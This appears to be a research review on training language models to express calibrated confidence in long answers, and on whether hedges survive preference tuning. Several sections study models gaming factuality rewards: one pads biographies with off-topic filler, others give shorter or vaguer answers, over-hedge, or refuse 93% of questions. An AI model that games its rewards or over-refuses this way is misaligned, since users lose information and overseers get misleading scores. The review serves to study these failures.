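The labels may matter more. A rating from 0 to 10 gives more information than a verdict of true or false, and an error of one or two points does less harm than a wrong verdict. VERISCORE also rejects many true claims, and the model is supposed to learn doubt from those rejections. CURE's DPO training used better information than its GRPO training, because Llama 3.3 70B could assign about 0.5 to inconclusive claims and also rewrite the reasoning. Comparing the two algorithms therefore also means comparing two kinds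 of supervision.

The format is another likely cause. LOVEC's model has to learn one number per sentence, whereas CURE's has to change the reasoning that leads to the number, with a single reward for the whole answer. RLMF, which also uses GRPO and a score after each sentence, improved faithfulness considerably, so the simpler format may be easier to train, although RLMF trains the scores to match the model's consistency rather than the truth.

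An experiment to settle the question would start with one model that already writes a probability after each claim. Every version would train on the same prompts, with the same checker and labels:

- DPO on pairs that differ only in the probabilities
- GRPO on complete new answers, once with a log score and once with a Brier score
- GRPO on fixed text, with several probabilities sampled for each claim and a separate reward for each one

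All versions should then score the same set of claims, which CURE's ablation did not require. A different checker, or people, should judge those claims. If GRPO works on fixed text but not on new answers, credit assignment is the problem. If the log score works and the Brier score doesn't, the reward is the problem. If all versions do well, CURE's difficulty probably comes from its labels or its long reasoning, and adding these back one at a time would show which.

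Until someone runs this experiment, the safest approach is to keep the claims fixed while training the confidence. Rewarding Doubt, LOVEC's DPO version and CURE's second stage all do this, which prevents the model from improving its confidence score by changing what it says. If the claims must change during that training, the reward should at least pass Tan and colleagues' test, and it should never be higher for stating a claim that the model assigns no chance of being true than for leaving that claim out.

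## What does a model leave out when it is trained on claim accuracy?

The share of true claims in an answer depends only on the claims it contains, so a model isn't penalized for omitting a date that the reader wanted. In the original Meitner biography, six of eight claims are true, or 75%. Each edit below raises that share without adding any information about Meitner. The last edit works only if the score ignores hedged claims, as LoGU's factual accuracy does.

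| Edit | Possible text | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Say less | Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna. | 2 of 2 |
| Be vaguer | Lise Meitner was a physicist who worked in Germany and won several awards. | 3 of 3 |
| Add filler | The original text, plus "Vienna is the capital of Austria" and three similar facts | 10 of 12 |
| Hedge nearly everything | Lise Meitner was a physicist. She may have been born in Vienna, possibly in 1878... | 1 of 1 |

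### Shorter and vaguer answers

The effect of saying less is easiest to see in short answers. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, gives a model 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. A model with a chance p of being right expects 3p − 1 points if it answers, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. On 500 factual questions, the released model was right on 5.7% of those it answered, up from 2.0% before training, much as its developers had reported. But refusals rose from 10% to 93% of the questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

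Another method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to three, mainly because its training data consisted of short answers. Its biographies still had the highest share of supported claims in the comparison, 37%, versus 35% for the untrained model.

Vagueness is harder to count. Band and colleagues were surprised that their model was more accurate on biographies after summary distillation than a model trained purely for accuracy. They attribute this to its higher proportion of less precise claims. They did not measure this, but their published sample fits the explanation. The accuracy-trained model's biography of Rory Byrne gives five years, at least one of them wrong (Byrne was born in 1944, not 1949), while the biography from the model with reader-based training contains no dates.

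Vagueness is sometimes an improvement, since a vague true claim is better than a precise false one. But a model that writes "several awards" only when it is unsure of the details can get the same accuracy score as one that is vague about everything.

### Filler

Amatya and colleagues call a claim filler if it is true but doesn't address the prompt. Between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained some, depending on the method, apart from FAITH's tiny answers. Another method they tested, FactGRPO, has a reward that rises with the number of such claims. Its main term is:

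supported claims ÷ (1 + all claims)

One FactGRPO model was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It wrote that it might have no information, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1. An ordinary attempt would score about 0.33, because only about a third of the claims in an average biography had support. An answer that stopped after saying it might have no information would have scored 0, because it would contain no claims to check.

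That model was trained without the reward's relevance term. The term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, and a second run that included it behaved much the same.

It is less clear that the reward taught the model to add filler. The published averages work out to 1.4 filler claims per biography for the untrained model and 1.1 for the FactGRPO model. On a broader set of factual requests, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. The training run was also only about a tenth as long as the original. The reward clearly allows this kind of gaming, but much of the filler was there before training. The counts are probably too high, because people agreed with only 55% of the automatic labels that marked a claim as irrelevant.

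### Hedging everything

Hedging too much can also raise a score that covers only confident claims. Mielke and colleagues' chatbot hedged almost all its answers, and LoGU's training made Llama hedge some facts it could state correctly.

A model can still score well on calibration by always stating its average accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* uses this to explain why the untrained Llama had a better Brier score on biographies than the fully trained CURE model (0.239 against 0.268). But uniformly low confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model also ranked its claims slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.691 against 0.676.

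### Rewards for coverage

One remedy is to specify what a good answer should contain. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric for each question, which listed required and optional points. Two language models wrote the rubrics and a third merged them. An answer's coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points it includes, and optional points count only if all the required ones are there. A vague claim such as "died in Europe" would not satisfy a rubric that requires the place of death, and filler does not raise the score.

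Qwen3 4B was trained with GRPO and several rewards. The grounding reward is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The combined reward gives a weight of 0.5 to grounding, 0.4 to coverage, and 0.1 to a general comparison with the untrained model's answer. The results are averages over four test sets.

| Reward (Qwen3 4B) | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score | Factual sentences per answer |
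|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Grounding, number of supported sentences, general comparison | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but made answers less complete. Rewarding the number of supported sentences made answers longer without raising coverage above its original level. The combined reward improved both grounding and coverage, though the gain in grounding was modest.

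The effect was stronger in a second model, based on Llama 8B. Training on grounding alone lowered its coverage score from 0.364 to 0.163. In early runs its answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. Training on an equal mix of grounding and coverage, without the general comparison, produced a coverage score of 0.457. With that mix, 49.9% of its answers were fully supported, almost the same as with grounding alone (51.2%).

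The grounding measure exaggerates the trade-off because a single unsupported sentence fails the whole answer, and longer answers have more chances to include one. On questions about a supplied document, one judge passed 85.5% of the answers from the Qwen model trained on grounding alone, which averaged 4.6 factual sentences. It passed 60.8% of the combined model's answers, which averaged 15.5. If errors in different sentences were independent, about 97% of sentences would be supported in both cases. The combined model's sentences were therefore probably about as reliable, and its answers contained over three times as many of them.

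Coverage rewards can't supply knowledge the model lacks. After training with any of these rewards, fewer than 1% of the biographies Qwen wrote from memory were free of unsupported sentences. None of the rewards increases when the model expresses doubt, although doing so would help most in these biographies.

### A price for each claim

CURE penalizes every claim instead of requiring a rubric. In its last training stage, the model earns 1 point for each true claim and loses 0.6 points for every claim, true or false, provided that the list of claims passes checks on relevance and format. A claim with probability p of being true therefore adds p − 0.6 points on average.

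This discourages both guessing and silence, but it still favours vagueness. In CURE's Haymarket example, the exact number of deaths has a 0.4 probability of being correct and loses 0.2 points on average, while the vaguer "several" has a 0.95 probability and gains 0.35. True filler would gain 0.4 points per claim if it passed the relevance check.

The usual threshold for keeping a claim at answer time is a stated probability of 0.8. *Think Through Uncertainty* plots accuracy against recall, the share of a reference list of facts that the answer contains, for different thresholds and penalties per claim. A user can trade accuracy against recall by changing the threshold, without retraining the model, but the penalty determines how good the available trade-offs are. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best curve, above those of the untrained model and an earlier reinforcement learning method. A penalty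 of 1 made the model too cautious, as one would expect, because a true claim then earns nothing and an empty list is the safest choice.

The curve takes accuracy from three sets of questions and recall from a fourth, so no point on it describes the accuracy and completeness of the same answers. Differences in how the text is split into claims may also affect the comparison, because CURE writes its own list of claims, while a separate program extracts them from the untrained model's answers.

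### Calibration-Aware Generation

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, train reasoning models to sort their material before they begin the answer. Their method, Calibration-Aware Generation (CAG), prepares its training examples in three steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VERISCORE checks the claims in each reasoning step. The step gets the label "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims has support, and otherwise "unreliable".
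3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely on the reliable steps. It omits or softens the other content and adds nothing new.

The model learns to produce both the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. In a second stage called distillation, smaller models write their own answers and learn to match the word probabilities of a larger CAG-trained model.

The table gives averages over five sets of questions. Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a typical number for that kind of question, capped at 100%. The main score combines the two for each answer.

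| Qwen3 8B | Combined score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.6 | 60.2 | 79.4 |
| Trained to abstain | 30.2 | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| Reward for supported claims, detail and relevance | 65.2 | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| Reward for having no contradicted claims | 65.8 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| CAG without distillation | 69.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| CAG with distillation | 70.6 | 69.7 | 76.8 |

CAG raised precision by about ten points while lowering recall slightly, and neither factuality reward did nearly as well. The comparison with abstention is less informative, because a refusal contains no supported claims and scores zero. It mainly confirms that refusing to give a long answer throws away the parts that are sound.

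The small loss in recall may understate how much useful information the answers lost. CAG made Qwen3 8B's answers 63% shorter. Some of the deleted text was surely padding or error, but recall stops rising once an answer reaches the typical number of supported claims. If that number is 20, an answer that goes from 40 supported claims to 20 still has a recall of 100%. Recall also doesn't depend on whether the remaining claims are the ones the user asked for. Since VERISCORE supplied both the training labels and the final scores, a test with rubrics would be more convincing.

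A step can also be labeled "reliable" even when only two of its five claims are supported, because Luo and colleagues got the best results with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5. This low threshold is more reasonable than it sounds, since VERISCORE rejects many true claims. But the final answer doesn't show the labels, and a reader can't tell a well-supported claim from one that barely passed.

### Drop the claim or hedge it?

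Dropping doubtful claims removes many true ones when the model's confidence is imprecise. Suppose 84% of a model's claims are true and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.667. These are CURE's figures on a set of error-prone questions. If the confidence scores for true and false claims follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that removes half of the false claims also removes 27% of the true ones. Accuracy rises from 84% to 89%, but about three quarters of the removed claims are true.

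The right threshold also depends on the reader. Someone looking for leads to investigate may want every claim with at least a 40% chance of being true, while someone choosing a drug dose may need at least 99%. Band and colleagues object to abstention because it gives the reader neither the plausible answers nor their likelihoods. In their example, a doctor who reads that a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right can still weigh the treatments.

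The argument for dropping unlikely claims instead of hedging them is that hedges take up space and, as the reader studies described earlier suggest, people may use confidence scores as a substitute for checking. Even with a hedge, a claim with a 10% chance of being true is more likely to mislead than to help. None of the training studies in this section tested the two approaches on readers, so the best rule is a matter of judgement.

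It seems sensible for a model to hedge claims it has moderate confidence in and drop the least likely ones, unless the user asked for that fact. In that case, the model should say it doesn't know. A reader who sees "I don't know where she died" in a biography of Meitner knows to look it up, whereas leaving out her death gives no sign that anything is missing. CURE's printed probabilities serve as hedges, but at its usual threshold of 0.8, it has already dropped the claims that most need hedging.

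### Do models act on the confidence they state?

If models used their stated confidence to decide what to say, developers could leave the choice to them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a different team from the rubric study, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned 0. The prompt stated the penalty λ, which ranged up to 100. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least:

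λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, more than 99%. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. Its decisions matched its stated confidence in only 26% of cases, and the other models ranged from 12% to 62%. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

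Applying the threshold from outside improved every model's score on these questions, but all the scores remained below the zero that a model would get by always abstaining. Much of the improvement therefore came from answering less often, so it is weak evidence that the stated confidence was accurate.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* takes a more favourable view, as its title indicates. Both views can be right if a model's internal confidence affects its choices but the number it writes doesn't. Training can also make the confidence a model writes down affect its answers. When Luo and colleagues switched labels in a CAG model's reasoning from "unreliable" to "reliable", its answers became longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter. For a model without such training, it is safer to have a program apply the confidence threshold.

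## Do stated hedges survive preference tuning?

Chat models usually go through preference tuning in addition to any calibration training, and there is good evidence that preference tuning can make a model sound more certain. No published experiment seems to have tested whether it also removes hedges that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

### From raters to output

In RLHF, the reward model learns from raters' choices, so if raters mildly dislike hedges, the language model can end up sounding more confident even if nobody intended it.

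*Relying on the Unreliable* looked for such a dislike at each of these points, in models and data from 2023 or earlier. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the pretrained model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning wrote more hedges than strengtheners (phrases such as "I'm certain"), while the RLHF version wrote more strengtheners.

The study then used an open reward model from OpenAssistant to score replies to questions about capital cities, with the replies worded in 30 common ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores is the log odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. If that holds here, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements means that a rater would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time.

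The bias in the preference data was much smaller. Across the datasets used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters preferred plain statements to both.

These percentages don't prove that raters object to hedging itself. People and models hedge more when they know less, so hedged answers may lose because they are worse in other ways. A reward model can still learn from such data that hedged answers tend to be bad, and then give a good answer a lower score because it hedges. That would explain why the bias was so much stronger in the reward model than in the data.

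In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models have a similar bias towards high numerical confidence scores. They appended random scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to answers from RewardBench, which pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Reward models consistently favoured an answer with a high score over the same answer with a low one, whether it was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

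DPO has no separate reward model, but the preference pairs can still introduce the bias. Leng and colleagues found the same preference for high confidence scores in Tulu 2 DPO 7B. They used it as a reward model by comparing the probability it gave each answer with the probability its reference copy gave.

Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. They opened some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. Their accuracy in choosing a right answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged.

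Some penalty for hedging is reasonable. Fein and colleagues say that a reward model that is good at a task should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The models they tested ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, so a language model trained with them isn't rewarded for hedging when it is likely to be wrong.

### Models before and after tuning

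Leng and colleagues compared two open models before and after preference tuning, one tuned with PPO and the other with DPO. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the models gave a wide range of confidence scores before tuning and mostly high scores afterward.

Later comparisons had similar results but don't isolate the effect of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues compared 30 models and found worse calibration in instruction-tuned versions than in base versions, but instruction tuning can include several kinds of training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on identical data in several ways, and found that SFT gave well-calibrated confidence while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Its DPO pairs used the correct label as the better answer, not a rater's choice, and for trivia and mathematics the worse answer was an empty string. Such pairs teach a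 model that any answer is better than none, so the worse calibration after DPO may be due more to the pairs than to DPO itself.

One proposed explanation is "preference collapse", which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. A model that learns to produce the preferred answer stops giving much probability to alternatives, including correct ones. If this happens, repeated samples will agree more often than the model's knowledge justifies, and hedges based on that agreement will be too weak.

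The chat format may also raise a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A model that writes a biography presents every claim as its own, so this bias could raise its confidence in all of them.

### Two ways to correct the reward

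Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, neither of which needs to know which answers are correct.

PPO-M retrains the reward model before PPO starts. Each answer, whether preferred or rejected, appears with both a high and a low confidence score. The reward model learns to favour the high score on preferred answers and the low score on rejected ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. A program removes the confidence score from the answer, and the reward model scores what is left. The program then compares this score with a running average of recent scores:

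reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 2 and an answer scores 3. With a stated confidence of 90%, the reward is 3 + 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 3.8, and with 10% it is 2.2. If the answer scores 1 instead, the reward is 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. The figures are averages over six datasets, calculated from the published results.

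| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| PPO without requests for confidence | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

Ordinary PPO slightly lowered Llama's ECE on four of the six datasets, although Leng and colleagues say it made calibration worse. It raised Mistral 7B's ECE on five of the six, by less than 0.02 each time. Llama's confidence scores became clearly worse when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score and the uncorrected reward model scored the responses. The AUROC then fell to 0.51, so the confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

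Both remedies prevented this damage and lowered ECE further, but they had little effect on ranking. PPO-M lowered Mistral's average AUROC to 0.52, from 0.54 with ordinary PPO. General ability didn't suffer much. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Llama scored 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C, compared with 8.00 with ordinary PPO and 7.34 before PPO. Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M to DPO and report a lower ECE without a loss of accuracy.

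The form of the rewards may explain why ranking hardly improved. PPO-C's reward, like LOVEC's, is linear in confidence, so it encourages exaggeration. PPO-M trains the reward model to recognize which answers deserve high confidence, but not how high that confidence should be.

Either method would also be hard to extend to long answers, because both score an answer as a whole. Raters may prefer a biography because it is thorough and well written, and the reward would then favour high confidence in all its claims, including the false ones.

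Fein and colleagues correct reward models without retraining them. Like Ji and colleagues, they find a direction in a model's activations that represents hedging. They find it by comparing hedged answers with direct ones, then remove the part of each activation that lies along it before the model computes its score. After this change, the reward models still favoured direct answers to questions they could judge correctly, but favoured hedged answers to questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

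The same technique was harder to tune when answers carried the labels "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. For one reward model, completely removing the relevant directions raised the correlation between its preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For the leading model, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the directions also contained useful information about its certainty.

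Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so it is unknown how much these rewards would improve its hedging. Developers had tried to stop newer reward models from favouring long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that several of these models now penalize length so much that they score short wrong answers above long right ones. A correction for hedging could also go too far and teach models to hedge everything.

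### Judges that mark down hedges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare answers when labeling preference data and evaluating finished models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges affect these judges. The researchers added hedges without changing the answers' content, then asked five models whether each answer matched a reference.

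| Judge | Correct GPT-4 answers accepted without a hedge | Accepted with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo did not penalize hedges, and Llama 3 70B was only slightly affected by them, so the penalty is not inevitable. Some of the rejections are also understandable, because a judge could mistake a hedge in the dataset such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" for a refusal.

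Hedges mattered more when the judge chose between two models. The judge, Llama 3 70B, preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, the share fell to 22.8%. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that hedging had made the better model much worse.

People did not share this bias when they checked answers against a reference. Their accuracy was 87.3% on answers without hedges and 87.0% on answers with them. This doesn't conflict with the bias in the preference data, because the tasks were different and a person can accept that a hedged answer is correct but still prefer one without the hedge.

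Some training methods penalize hedges intentionally. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to caption images and multiplies its reward by about 0.9 for each hedge beyond a free allowance, which is larger for long captions. Five extra hedges cut the reward by about 39%. The penalty is meant to stop the model from gaming its judge by hedging everything. But the method detects hedges by matching words such as "possibly" and "probably", so it penalizes a justified hedge as much as an evasive one. In a biography of an obscure person, many hedges could be justified.

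### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Benchmarks put similar pressure on developers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer with some made-up content. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

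This kind of scoring gives developers little reason to preserve accurate hedges either, because hedging can lower a model's score but can't raise it. A wrong answer earns 0 with or without a hedge, while a hedged right answer earns 1 if the judge ignores the hedge and possibly 0 if it doesn't.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them, and over three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

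They propose stating the scoring system in the question, for example that an error loses 3 points and that the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. To test this, they tried a simple way to reduce errors in four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. With ordinary scoring, this method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a scoring system equivalent to losing 1 point per error, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

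The experiment shows that a different scoring system would favour more careful models, but it doesn't show that developers would change their training in response. The experiment also allows only three outcomes: right, wrong and no answer. Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to wording such as "I would guess". Scoring a long answer with hedged claims would require this.

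These scoring systems have proved difficult to use as training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that gave the model a random target for each question and set the penalty for errors based on that target. The model did not learn to adapt to different targets, and the method's developers blamed noise from sampling targets across the full range. This is plausible because the penalty for an error is 1 point at a target of 50% but 99 points at a target of 99%, so a few questions with very high targets could dominate the training.

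### Does trained hedging last?

To find out whether hedges survive, researchers would have to calibrate a model, apply ordinary preference tuning and then measure its calibration again. Most calibration methods instead start from models that have already been through preference tuning. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and RLMF, for example, show that training can restore hedges, but they don't test whether the hedges last through later preference tuning. Band and colleagues started from a pretrained model but did not apply preference tuning afterwards.

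The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Leng and colleagues trained Llama with PPO, asking it for confidence scores and using an uncorrected reward model. Llama's scores were weakly related to its accuracy before this training and almost unrelated afterwards. But nobody had first trained Llama to state its confidence accurately, and the scores of a model with that training might hold up better.

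A calculation shows how much could depend on the training settings. According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the usual RLHF objective is:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

Here β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. If hedging a claim costs d points of reward, the best solution to this objective multiplies the odds of hedging by e^(−d/β). Suppose a calibrated model hedges 90% of the claims it has doubts about and 10% of the claims it knows well, and that half of its claims are doubtful:

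| d ÷ β | Doubtful claims hedged | Well-known claims hedged | Share of unhedged claims that are doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 55% | 1.5% | 31% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.2% | 46% |

The remaining hedges are still well placed, and a test of only hedged claims might even show an improvement. But a plain statement no longer indicates that the model knows the fact. This matters because readers rely on plain statements. In a trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people did so nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on statements with strengtheners.

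Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, and the penalty for a hedge varies from claim to claim. Even without a penalty, hedges could fade if the model trains for a long time on answers that contain no hedges. Still, the calculation suggests that trained hedging is more likely to weaken than to disappear all at once.

Hedges can survive preference tuning. LoGU's DPO stage, which used pairs whose preferred answers place hedges well, made Mistral 7B's hedges slightly more accurate. The choice of preferred answer seems to matter more than the algorithm.

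### Ways to protect hedges

Researchers have proposed several protections, and most have some experimental support. None of the experiments tests whether the hedges in a long answer survive ordinary preference tuning.

| Protection | What researchers have tested | What they have not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate last | Calibration of models that have already been through preference tuning | Whether it survives another round of tuning |
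| Correct the reward | PPO-M and PPO-C, with one score per short answer | A separate score or hedge for each claim |
| Mask the confidence tokens | Masking in CURE while it trains claims to be true | Masking during preference tuning |
| Add hedges by rewriting | Turning RLMF's scores into hedges | Whether the scores stay accurate if the model that writes them is tuned again |

Calibrating last is the simplest protection, because no later training can undo the calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* also uses this order. But calibration may damage what the model learned before, as when Faithful Uncertainty Tuning made Qwen3 8B much less accurate. Developers who update a model regularly would also have to recalibrate it after each round of preference tuning.

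Correcting the reward addresses the cause and lets both kinds of training run together. PPO-M and PPO-C are the only protections in the table that researchers have tested during preference tuning. Changing the DPO loss has achieved less so far. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a modified DPO loss reduced confident false answers by about 5%, from 1,718 to 1,627, after training on a set of human preferences from Anthropic, but ECE stayed at about 0.36.

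*Relying on the Unreliable* suggests correcting the preference data instead, by adding more hedged examples, training raters to notice their bias, or swapping some labels. The study did not test these ideas, and it warns that swapping labels could introduce new biases.

Masking makes the update skip the words or numbers that express confidence, as in CURE's last stage. Masking alone would not be enough in preference tuning, because a low score left in the reward model's input may lower the reward for the whole answer, and the model will then learn to avoid claims that need low scores. The confidence scores should therefore also be removed before the answer goes to the reward model, as in PPO-C. This is easy with a number in brackets but harder with a hedge, because removing "may have" from a sentence changes its grammar. Even with both steps, training the claims can affect the confidence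 scores, as in CURE.

With rewriting, the main model states its confidence only as numbers, and a separate model turns them into hedges. Preference tuning can then change the style of the main text without removing the hedges. It could still make the numbers less accurate, and the rewriting model may have its own bias against hedges. A method that estimates confidence from repeated samples would be less reliable if preference tuning made the samples agree more.

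For now, the most cautious choice is to calibrate after preference tuning and keep confidence as numbers until the final rewrite. If more preference tuning has to follow, a program should remove the numbers from the reward model's input. The developer should also measure calibration before and after that tuning on the same set of claims, including how many unhedged claims are false.

Most of the missing experiment could reuse existing code. Researchers could train a model with RLMF or LoGU, then tune four copies of it. The first would get ordinary DPO or PPO, the second a version with a corrected reward, and the third a version with masked and hidden scores. The fourth would train on preference data without any hedges, which would show whether the model hedges less when nothing penalizes hedging.
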